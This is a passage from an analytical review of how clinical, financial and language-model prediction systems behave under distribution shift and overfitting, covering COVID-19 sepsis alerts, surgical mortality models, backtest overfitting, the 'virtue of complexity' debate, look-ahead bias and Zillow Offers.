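The case does not prove that capacity helped either. Version 2 also had different predictors and a new training definition, which Wong and colleagues used to judge both models. The four systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients, while version 1 used fixed weights. To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would have to fit a penalised regression to the same local records, with the same predictors and definition.

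How much tuning helps is just as uncertain. All four systems tuned version 2, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. The untuned version had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay at the hospitals near Boston, which is within the range for the tuned versions, though patients and methods differed. A hospital could measure the effect of tuning by running the tuned and untuned versions silently on the same patients.

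Tuning also changes what a validation tests. If each hospital trains the model on its own data, testing it there is a form of temporal validation, because the test patients come later but from the same distribution as the training patients, or one close to it. Success at four systems then shows that Epic's procedure works in different places, but gives little evidence about whether a model tuned in Michigan would work in Oregon. A tuned model can also learn local shortcuts, as Zech and colleagues' network did with different departments' scanners, and it will become outdated as local practice changes. Dutta and colleagues found no week-to-week decline, but their test lasted less than six months.

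These problems are manageable for common conditions. Mass General Brigham's 250,000 training encounters would have included several thousand cases of sepsis at the rate that Dutta and colleagues later observed, but only about 125 cases of a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000. Local tuning therefore helps least with rare diseases.

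## What COVID-19 showed about prediction for a new disease

In early 2020, hospitals were running prediction models whose training data contained no patients with COVID-19. Within weeks, researchers were also building new models for the disease from its first cases. The pandemic therefore provides evidence on how existing models perform when a new disease appears and how well developers can model one quickly.

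The effect of COVID-19 itself on prediction models is hard to isolate, because hospitals also cancelled planned operations and reorganised their wards during the pandemic. These changes could make a model less accurate even for patients who did not have COVID-19.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model in four American health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. It counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients per day (9%) three weeks before that date and 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after it.

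The number of patients had fallen by 35%, largely because hospitals postponed operations on relatively healthy people. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts per day, a 43% increase. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

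The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. The remaining patients were sicker, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

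### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, predicted deaths around the time of surgery at a university hospital in Munich. They trained gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on patients from before the pandemic, using about 12,000 possible inputs known before the operation. They then tested both models on later patients:

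| Period | Patients | Deaths | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 (AUROC from held-out patients) | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| April–May 2020 (first wave) | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| October 2020–May 2021 (second wave) | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| June–October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.899 |

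The fall in AUROC is uncertain because there were only 22 deaths in the first wave. The boosted trees' 95% confidence interval for that period, 0.871 to 0.957, includes their earlier score. The rise in false alarms is clearer. At a fixed threshold, the trees wrongly flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% during the first wave, while their sensitivity was 72% before and 77% during it. As with the sepsis model, the most visible effect was that more patients triggered an alarm.

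Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on data from the same hospital up to December 2019. Their average AUROC was 0.92 for patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 for patients from April and May. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so prevalence shift cannot explain the fall. Using a simpler model did not avoid the problem. The AUROC of a penalised regression fell from 0.94 to 0.90, and the average for the neural networks fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

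The first-wave patients were the same 2,251 people, of whom 22 died, so this is not independent confirmation. Kagerbauer and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most types of model, but they calculated these by treating each model as a separate observation. Testing 269 models on the same 22 deaths does not make up for having so few.

Another 380 models had modifications meant to make them more robust, which gave older data less weight, used only the last six months of data, or rescaled the numerical inputs. None of these modifications prevented the decline.

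The figures for early 2020 suggest that some changes in the data began before the first wave of the pandemic. Andonov and colleagues noted that anaesthetists recorded the ASA score, a rating of a patient's general health, more often once the pandemic began. It was missing for 29% of patients before April 2020 and 20% in the first wave. But in Kagerbauer and colleagues' data, it was missing for only 16% in January to March 2020, so recording had improved before the first wave. The share of scored patients in the third of the five ASA classes, those with severe illness, had also risen by then, from about 20% to 25%, and it was 26% in the first wave. But orders for red blood cells, an important input to the models, changed abruptly, from 31% of patients just before the wave to 38% during it.

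Andonov and colleagues also retrained their models with the first-wave data included. Retraining lowered the AUROC for June to September 2020 from 0.931 to 0.907 for the trees and from 0.907 to 0.747 for the network. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because a change may be temporary.

The data support this only weakly. First-wave patients made up about 2% of the new training data, and the researchers tuned each model afresh. The retrained network was already worse on its own held-out patients (0.877 compared with 0.942), nearly all of whom came from before the pandemic. The comparison may also not use the same patients. The retrained trees' reported sensitivity of 46% (confidence interval 19% to 75%) matches 6 out of 13 deaths, but 61 patients died in that period. Andonov and colleagues' suggestion to run the old and new models side by side for a while is still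 sensible.

### General deterioration scores at Michigan

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to need intensive care or die. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared it at the University of Michigan with their own model, PICTURE, and with NEWS, a simple points score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. They had trained PICTURE on patients from 2014–2018, and the index was also older than the pandemic. The AUROCs per hospital stay were:

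| Model | Patients without COVID-19, 2019 (21,740 stays) | Patients with COVID-19, 2020 (607 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| PICTURE | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| NEWS | 0.797 | 0.773 |

Patel and colleagues list another group of 392 COVID-19 patients at Michigan, in whom the index had an AUROC of 0.79. The groups may overlap, but none of these results suggests that the index failed on COVID-19.

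A deterioration model estimates the probability of intensive care or death from a patient's current signs, whatever the cause, so unlike a diagnostic model it does not have to identify the disease. Severe COVID-19 often leads to respiratory failure, which doctors had already treated and recorded many times. If a patient with rapid breathing and low oxygen is in similar danger whether the cause is COVID-19 or another pneumonia, P(Y|X) hardly changes. The new disease is then mainly a covariate shift towards patients with breathing problems, and the training data already contain many such patients.

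PICTURE's inputs fit this explanation. Breathing rate, oxygen support, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness had the most influence on its predictions for COVID-19 patients. Its developers left out most treatments because these vary between diseases and hospitals. They also filled in missing values in a way that makes it harder for the model to learn from which tests staff had ordered. These choices removed some possible shortcuts, although the study does not show how much they contributed to the result.

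Even when a model still ranks patients well, the same score may correspond to a different risk than before. About 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others. At a threshold an earlier study had suggested for COVID-19, the index had a sensitivity of 45%, a specificity of 92% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 58%. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in the patients without COVID-19, their lower rate of deterioration would reduce the PPV to about 19%.

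*Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) reported a contrary result, with an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69) in 500 COVID-19 stays. Patel and colleagues list this study under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the first author's institution, but the patients were again from Michigan, so a change of hospital cannot explain the lower score.

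The patients and the outcome were different, however. Mu and colleagues included only patients who needed extra oxygen, and they counted heated high-flow oxygen as deterioration, while Cummings and colleagues did not count it as an outcome. This treatment accounted for 179 of the 218 deteriorations among Mu and colleagues' COVID-19 stays (including those used for tuning). According to Cummings and colleagues, the index also records whether a patient needs oxygen but not how much. In a group where everyone needs oxygen, that input cannot distinguish between patients.

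Yet it was possible to predict which of these patients would get worse. MCURES, an index developed at Michigan, had an AUROC of 0.80 for the same hospital stays. It uses the oxygen flow rate, other measures of breathing, and blood gases. The oxygen flow rate may explain much of the difference in performance, although Mu and colleagues did not test this. A general score can work for a new disease only if its inputs distinguish the patients who get worse from those who don't.

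### The first models for COVID-19

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, searched for new models up to 7 April 2020 and found 66 in 51 studies. Of these, 47 diagnosed the disease (34 from medical images), 16 predicted its course, and three predicted who in the general population would need hospital care. Reported AUROCs for diagnosis ranged from 0.65 to more than 0.99. The reviewers judged every model to be at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

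Some of the studies were far too small. For example, Yu and colleagues developed a model to predict severe illness using data from 105 children, eight of whom were severely ill. They reported a perfect score but tested the model only on its training data, so the result may be entirely due to overfitting.

A larger dataset would not have fixed every problem. Several studies excluded patients who had neither recovered nor died when data collection ended. This removes people with long illnesses and leaves those who recovered or died quickly, who may be easier to classify. Gozes and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.996 on a test in which the patients with COVID-19 were Chinese and those without it were American. A network could have scored just as well by recognising the scanner or the hospital, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiments.

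Even a genuine predictor could soon lose its value. Sun and colleagues modelled patients at an infectious-disease clinic in Singapore, and their best model included recent travel to China and contact with a known case. It had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a similar model without these inputs. Travel to China was informative in early 2020 but would have been much less so once the virus was spreading within Singapore.

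Because COVID-19 cases were scarce, DeCaprio and colleagues instead predicted hospital admission for pneumonia and similar illnesses, using data on 1.5 million Americans. They predicted these admissions with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81, but they could not use these data to test whether the same people were at risk from COVID-19.

Roberts and colleagues reached a similarly negative conclusion in a 2021 review of models for chest X-rays and CT scans. In the same year, DeGrave and colleagues showed that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. The images with and without COVID-19 often came from different collections, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis.

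Specialised models for the course of the disease also did little better than simple measurements. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* tested published models on 411 patients with COVID-19. The highest AUROC was 0.78, achieved by NEWS2 (an updated NEWS) for deterioration within 24 hours and by a new model for deterioration within 14 days. The AUROC was 0.76 for oxygen saturation alone in predicting deterioration in hospital, and also 0.76 for age alone in predicting death.

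More careful work was possible within months. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* describes a logistic regression based on 74,944 patients recruited at 260 British hospitals between February and August 2020. Researchers chose the candidate predictors in advance from earlier scores and from what doctors had learned about the disease. They tested the approach across eight regions and then tested the final model in London, which had supplied no development data. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score*, a study from a Swiss hospital, describes this model and a related one for mortality as valid and better than other tools. These results suggest that a new disease can be modelled, even though the first models were poor, but the British test could not measure how the model would perform in later waves.

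### A disease that kept changing

Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, examined shift within the first year of the pandemic. They trained models at a hospital in Linz, Austria, to detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests, with a laboratory test for the virus as the correct answer. Most of the patients without the disease came from 2019, before the virus reached Austria. For gradient-boosted trees, the AUROC depended heavily on how the researchers chose the test patients:

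- With a random split of all patients from 2019 and 2020, it was 0.963.
- With a random split but only 2020 patients in the test, it was 0.917.
- With training data up to October 2020 and a test on November and December, it was 0.814.

All six kinds of model that Roland and colleagues tried showed both declines. The first decline does not mean that the model became worse, because the people who tested negative in 2020 were harder to tell apart from COVID-19 patients than the average hospital patient of 2019. Doctors in 2020 mostly tested people they suspected of having the disease, and even those without it often had similar symptoms.

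The second decline reflects both a shift and a shortage of training cases. Only 291 patients had tested positive by the end of October, compared with 785 in the last two months of the year, so the random split gave the model more than twice as many positive cases to learn from as the split by date. The researchers could have isolated the effect of time by training a model on a random sample with equally few cases. But the lower figure was the relevant one for a hospital in October 2020, which had only the earlier cases.

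Roland and colleagues recommend frequent retraining with more weight on recent patients, which they report improved their results. Their circumstances differed from those behind the warning from Munich, which appears to contradict this advice. In Linz, each month added more cases of the disease that the model had to detect, whereas the two unusual months in Munich added 22 deaths, and the mix of operations then largely returned to normal. Retraining is more likely to help when the new data are plentiful and the change lasts, but nobody could have known in May 2020 how long it would last.

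Outcomes also changed. Shappell and colleagues found that mortality from sepsis associated with the virus fell from 33.4% in the spring of 2020 to 14.9% in late 2022, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model that correctly predicted the average risk for the spring 2020 patients would have predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred among the late 2022 patients. Changes in treatment, immunity, viral variants and the mix of patients could all have contributed, and some of these are concept shifts.

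### Training cut-offs in language models

A language model's training data contain no text written after its training cut-off date. A model with a cut-off in mid-2019 could not have named COVID-19, because the name did not exist yet. It might still have described a severe viral pneumonia of unknown cause and advised isolating the patient. That answer would have been useful in January 2020, but it counts as wrong under recall@1.

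A model with access to a search engine can retrieve text newer than its training cut-off, but it can't retrieve what nobody has written yet, and early publications may be unreliable. A search for COVID-19 prediction models in April 2020 would have returned many of the ones that Wynants and colleagues advised against using.

To measure the effect of a model's training cut-off, researchers need cases of a disease first described after that date. They should test the same model on these cases with and without search, and compare the results with those for older diseases of similar difficulty. Recent case reports alone are not enough, because a patient described in 2026 may have a disease that textbooks have covered for decades. For the same reason, MINT's low recall@1 on diseases outside its specialised training set does not measure this effect.

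New variants and revised guidelines also test whether a model replaces outdated information. An older guideline may appear in thousands of training documents and its revision in none. A model with search may find both versions and must then use the newer one. Better search might correct outdated answers without improving the model's medical reasoning, so testers should count them separately from other errors.

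### What one pandemic can establish

COVID-19 is a single new disease, however many hospitals studied it, so it cannot show how often models will fail on future diseases. Estimating that would require a sample of diseases as well as a sample of patients. A single disease can still disprove a general claim, and PICTURE is a counterexample to the claim that a model always fails on a disease absent from its training data.

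General deterioration models had an advantage with COVID-19 because it often causes respiratory failure, and ward staff already monitored breathing and oxygen levels. If a new disease damaged the liver or nerves for weeks before affecting these signs, the models' scores could stay normal until late in the illness.

The speed and scale of the pandemic also made later modelling easier. The British researchers recruited almost 75,000 patients in less than seven months. An emerging disease that affected one person in a million would produce fewer than 70 cases in Great Britain, too few for most of the methods that worked for COVID-19.

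A disease that rare also would not double the share of patients who trigger alerts or cause hospitals to cancel operations. The Michigan nurses noticed a problem because it affected patients throughout the hospital. If a model missed a handful of people with a new illness, nurses would see no change in the number of alerts.

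## Trading, credit and pricing models when markets change

COVID-19 exposed clinical models to one abrupt change, while traders, lenders and house buyers face changing conditions all the time. Their models therefore offer further evidence on overfitting and distribution shift, although prediction is harder in finance than in medicine in several ways.

Signals in stock prices are weak. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, note that people have tried to forecast the market for more than a century, and that most standard predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, have forecast it poorly on new data. The historical record is also short, since the monthly American data that researchers often use, from 1927 to 2020, cover about 1,100 months. Researchers cannot add past months to this record the way a hospital can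 add patients from other hospitals.

Traders also change what they are trying to predict. If a model correctly predicts that a share will rise on Monday, its users buy on Friday, which raises Friday's price and leaves less of a rise for Monday. The pattern fades as more investors use it. Clinical predictions can affect outcomes too, as when a sepsis alert leads to early treatment, but pneumonia does not become harder to recognise when more hospitals use the same model.

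### Backtest overfitting

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Investors often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return and scaled to one year. Guo and colleagues calculated that holding the American stock market had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 between 1931 and 2020.

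A researcher who tries enough strategies will find one with a high Sharpe ratio even if none of them has any skill. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how high. Over y years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N independent strategies then has an expected Sharpe ratio of about

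(1/√y) × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

For 100 strategies, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket equals 2.53. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio will therefore be about 2.5 in a one-year backtest, five times the market's, and about 1.1 in a five-year backtest, but an investor who buys the strategy should expect a ratio of zero.

Longer backtests are more reliable, but the number of strategies tried matters just as much. With two years of data, a researcher can try only seven independent strategies before the best one is likely to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. With five years, the limit is 45. Researchers who publish backtests almost never report how many strategies they tried, so readers cannot correct for it.

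Simple models can also overfit. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the best of 128 strategies without skill has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 over one year. Each version is far simpler than a neural network, but the overfitting comes from choosing among them. Limiting a model's capacity therefore does not prevent overfitting unless the researcher also limits how many versions are tried.

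Bailey and colleagues demonstrate this with a seasonal trading rule that has four settings: the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They tested all 8,800 combinations on about four years of artificial daily prices that followed a random walk, so there was no seasonal pattern to find. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard significance test gave a probability of less than 1% that its true value was below zero. The formula would give about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, and the actual figure is lower at least partly because many of the rules overlap.

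Such a rule never worked, though its users may blame its later failure on a change in the market or on competitors discovering the pattern. A fall in performance after a backtest is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift unless the number of attempts is known.

A held-out period gives less protection against overfitting than it seems to. If a researcher tests 100 strategies on it and reports the best, they have used the held-out period to select the strategy. Researchers also know how markets behaved in past decades, which may influence the strategies they try. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, using prices from after the announcement.

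Clinical developers who compare many models on one small test set have a similar problem. With 22 deaths, as in the first pandemic wave in Munich, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.91 is about 0.02. If the models' errors were independent, the best of 100 equally good models could appear about 0.05 better than it is. The actual effect would be smaller, because models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors.

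Overfitting can also cause losses. In random data without memory, Bailey and colleagues found that the strategies with the best backtests later performed no better or worse than the others. They then simulated strategies whose cumulative profits tend to return to a long-run level, with half of any deviation disappearing in about 138 trading periods. Among these, choosing the strategy with the best backtest meant choosing one that was about to lose money. They suggest that crowded trades, economic cycles and bursting bubbles have this effect in real markets, but a simulation cannot show how often.

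### The case for very large models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, challenge the usual advice to keep forecasting models small. They argue mathematically that when a model has more parameters than observations, adding parameters generally raises its accuracy and Sharpe ratio. They also report large gains in predicting the American stock market. Their companion paper, *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), extends the claim to every asset class, even for models with tens of thousands of predictors and fewer than 20 observations.

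One of their experiments starts with 15 monthly variables, including dividend yields, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's market return. They form random combinations of these variables and take the sine and cosine of each, which produces 12,000 features. Every month, a regression fits one coefficient per feature to the previous 12 months and predicts the next month's return. The strategy invests in the market in proportion to the forecast. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the minimum-norm rule fits all 12 returns perfectly, which is the setting of benign overfitting.

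In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) explains why this result surprised financial economists. They expected to need decades of data to learn anything from the 15 variables, because the variables change slowly and returns are very noisy. Successful prediction from 12 months of data would overturn that view.

### What the model does with twelve months

Nagel shows that the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns:

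forecast = w₁ × (last month's return) + … + w₁₂ × (return 12 months ago)

The weight of each month depends on how closely its 15 variables resemble the current ones. With very many random features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their variables. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. (The final weights also account for how similar the past months are to one another.)

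Because the variables change slowly, the most recent months are nearly always the most similar to the present and receive the highest weights. The model therefore invests as if recent gains will continue, a strategy called momentum. When the variables fluctuate more, all past months are less similar to the present, so the weights shrink and the model invests less.

Nagel built a rule that imitates this behaviour without any fitting. It averages the last 12 returns with weights that decline steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides the result by the recent variance of the 15 variables. He compared the rule with the large model by their information ratios, which measure the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, divided by its volatility. He then repeated the comparison on two altered datasets:

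| Data | 12,000 features | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered so that gains tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Changes in the variables randomly reversed in sign | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, the fixed rule did better than the large model and accounted for about two-thirds of the model's unexplained return. When Nagel altered the returns so that momentum would lose money, the model still followed momentum and lost. A model that had learned from the returns should have stopped following momentum or traded against it. The size of the loss is uncertain (t = −1.8), but Nagel also found that the model's weights kept the same pattern.

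The third test removed much of the information the variables might contain about future returns, but preserved their slow movement and their volatility at each point in time. Performance hardly changed. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test in which the model failed, but their artificial variables had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its investment in turbulent periods. Both results are consistent with Nagel's explanation.

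Forecasting with a weighted average of past outcomes is not a fault in itself, since ordinary linear regression does the same and also computes the weights from the inputs. Learning consists of giving weight to the right past cases. With a century of data, the large model could find earlier periods with similar dividend yields and interest rates and average what followed, but with 12 months it has little to choose from except recent and slightly less recent months.

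### A comparison with the historical average

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant term in the regression, so that the model could fall back on the average return of its training window. They compared its Sharpe ratios with those of a strategy that simply uses this 12-month average as its forecast:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
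| 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen from the training data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Like the 12-month average, which it closely tracked, the large model succeeded before 1975 and failed afterwards. Its squared forecast error was 1–2% higher than the average's in both periods. When Guo and colleagues used the training data to set the penalty on large coefficients, the penalty was at its maximum in 48% of months, which effectively removes all 12,000 features. When they replaced the features with those from other, randomly chosen periods, about two-thirds of the runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original.

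They show, too, that double descent can occur when there is nothing to learn. In a simple case with features of equal variance that contain no information, let c be the number of features divided by the number of observations. If c is greater than 1, fitting the noise increases the squared error by

σ² / (c − 1)

where σ² is the noise variance. The increase is 10σ² at c = 1.1, σ² at c = 2 and only 0.001σ² at c = 1,000. Anyone who plots performance against the number of features will see it improve steadily, although the model is only becoming less harmful. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that a model has found a signal. The relevant comparison is with a forecast that uses no features at all.

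The 15 variables may still contain some information. Over the whole period, the return that remained after accounting for the historical average had a t-statistic of 1.46, which is compatible with a small real effect or with none. The formula also assumes independent errors, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that market returns are a time series whose volatility changes.

Nagel disagrees with Guo and colleagues about which simple rule the large model behaves like. Guo and colleagues find that Nagel's rule adds nothing significant to the historical average. But in both analyses, a rule with no fitted coefficients on the features does about as well as the large model with 12,000.

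### What remains of the claim

In 2025, Kelly and Malamud replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the recent criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They have a reasonable answer to one of these criticisms. According to Nagel, the economist Daniel Buncic found that complexity stops helping once the forecasts from many random draws of the features are averaged. Kelly and Malamud respond that an average of many small models is itself a large model, so the comparison is no longer between a simple model and a complex one.

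The mathematical claim also still holds, because it assumes that the variables contain a signal. A large model with suitable penalties can then capture patterns that a small one misses. Guo and colleagues prove that without a signal, the best penalty is infinite. These results are compatible, and neither can show whether the variables used to predict the stock market contain a signal. Nagel points out that even in Kelly and colleagues' own theory, a model with ten times as many parameters as observations reaches only about a seventh of the Sharpe ratio available to an investor who knew the true pattern.

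The 12-month experiment does not support the claim, because a momentum rule explains most of its result. Longer histories of many individual stocks provide better evidence. Nagel cites research by Didisheim and colleagues in which large models had substantially higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12. He takes this as a sign that these models learned real patterns, since the large model for the whole market did worse with longer training windows.

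The form of the penalty also affects performance. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares minimum-norm models, which use every feature a little, with sparse models, which set most coefficients to zero. With 180 months of training data, the sparse model had the lower Sharpe ratio even at 1,000 features per month, but overtook the minimum-norm model when the number of features rose further. A ranking of methods at one number of features may therefore not hold at another.

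Larger models usually need more years of training data, but going further back adds more years in which markets worked differently. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) examines this tradeoff. Hospitals have the same problem when they decide how many years of records to include.

The dispute also bears on Lukas's argument that extra capacity amplifies noise when conditions change. The model with 12,000 features was useless for forecasting, but its error was only 1–2% higher than that of the historical average. The extra capacity therefore did little damage, and the harm came from users believing that the model had learned something.

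### Language models that remember the market

Investors now use large language models to judge from a news report whether a company's share price will rise. Backtests of these forecasts are also prone to look-ahead bias, a form of data leakage. The training data for a model completed in 2024 probably includes reports of what happened to cruise lines in 2020. If a researcher gives the model a headline from February 2020 and asks for a forecast, its answer may draw on those later reports rather than the headline. The same bias affects tests of a model's diagnostic ability that use published cases.

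*DatedGPT* (2026) measures this bias with 12 language models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The training data end in 2013 for the first model and one year later for each model after it, up to 2024. The instructions used in the last stage of training also come only from documents dated no later than each model's final year. The researchers tested the models' forecasts of stock returns from 61,000 news headlines, each about one company on one day.

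Without look-ahead, the forecasts had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Models whose training data covered the outcome period gained another 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation, significant at the 1% level. So the models could extract useful information from the headlines, and this overlap made them look even better. The Sharpe ratio of 3.20 comes from a backtest, so its meaning depends on how many versions of the strategy the researchers tried and what trading would have cost.

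These models have 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models can store more facts, so their look-ahead bias may be greater, but *DatedGPT* does not measure this.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes a different approach and estimates how far an existing model's forecasts depend on memorised outcomes. The measure collapses for events after the model's training cut-off. This is what one would expect if it detects memory. The paper also reviews the usual remedies and finds each incomplete:

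- Researchers can hide company names, but other details in the text may still reveal the company.
- They can instruct the model to use only information from before a certain date, but it may not be able to separate what it learned before and after that date.
- They can test only on events after the cut-off, which removes the bias but leaves a short test period.
- They can train new models on dated text, as in *DatedGPT*, but this is expensive and does not help anyone who wants to evaluate a different model.

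The short test period is a serious limitation. Under the formula of Bailey and colleagues, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 16% chance of a negative result in one year and about 24% in six months, so a few bad months after the cut-off do not prove that earlier success came from memory. The market may also have changed at about the same time. Comparing models with different cut-offs on the same days avoids this ambiguity, because market conditions are the same and only one model's training data could include the outcome.

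The same design would suit medicine. Few diseases are recent enough to have emerged after a current model's training cut-off. With a series of models that have yearly cut-offs, researchers could use many more diseases, because each would have emerged after some of the cut-offs and before others.

### Credit scores in the pandemic

A credit score ranks borrowers by their risk of failing to repay. A lender also needs to know the level of that risk to set interest rates and keep reserves against losses. The pandemic affected these two uses differently.

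The trade publication Risk.net reported in *As Covid snaps credit models, lenders turn to stress-testing* that banks' models of default probability and the resulting losses were losing predictive power. It said banks were turning to scenario analysis, which estimates losses under assumed economic conditions. *Credit Bureau scores in period of uncertainty* (2021), a study by the credit bureau Creditinfo of some of its own markets, concluded that the crisis might have changed average risk levels but that the bureau's scores were still highly predictive.

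Creditinfo sells such scores, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation. But the two accounts are compatible. Suppose a lender has two groups of borrowers with default risks of 2% and 6%, and a recession doubles both. The score still ranks the two groups correctly, but the lender expects only half its actual losses. Several clinical models also kept their AUROC while their calibration shifted.

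A crisis that hits some industries much harder than others can change the ranking too. A restaurant with a perfect payment record may become riskier than a supermarket supplier with a mediocre one. In early 2020, Creditinfo gave lenders in the Baltic countries an additional COVID-19 score for companies. It combined the ordinary credit score with indicators for each industry and relied partly on expert judgement. This suggests the ordinary score did not capture everything lenders needed to know.

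Relief measures made it harder to tell how well any of these models worked. Banking Exchange's *How will the Pandemic Impact Credit Scores?* describes programmes by American governments and lenders that reduced the reporting of new missed payments. A borrower who had lost her job might have stopped paying but still have a clean record. Judged against that record, a model that failed to predict her default would look more accurate than one that predicted it.

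Retraining on such records could make a model worse. If payment relief went mainly to people in struggling industries, a new model might associate working in those industries with low credit risk. This is a concept shift in the recorded outcome, and it reverses when the relief ends. A hospital faces a similar risk if it retrains a model on data from a period when it changed whom it tested.

### Zillow Offers

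Zillow, an American property website, ran Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. In November 2021 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. Zillow Group (2021) reported writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter.

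Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, and that expanding further would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Spread over the homes it bought, the write-down was about $31,000 per home. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, so the error was very roughly 8% of a home's price.

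An 8% error would be unremarkable in an online estimate that a homeowner reads out of curiosity, but it was expensive for Zillow because the company had committed billions of dollars based on such forecasts. How many homes to buy and how much margin to leave for error were business decisions.

Operational problems also contributed. A month before the closure, Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts, blaming a renovation backlog and limited capacity. Homes that wait for renovation sell later, so the company has to forecast their prices further ahead, usually with less accuracy. Zillow said capacity problems had also delayed sales from the third quarter to the fourth.

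The expected fourth-quarter losses came mainly from homes that Zillow had not yet bought. RISMedia (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Zillow had 8,200 homes under contract, in addition to about 9,800 it already held. By the time Zillow knew its offers had been too high, it had already made many of them, so this part of the loss reflects how quickly it committed to purchases before it could see its results.

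Using the forecasts to make offers may have caused a further problem. Suppose every home on a street is worth $400,000, and a model overestimates half of them by $20,000 and underestimates the other half by $20,000. The model is right on average, but if owners accept only the offers that are too high, the buyer overpays by $20,000 on every purchase. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because it would include homes whose owners would have refused the offers. Zillow did not say in its announcement how much of the loss arose this way.

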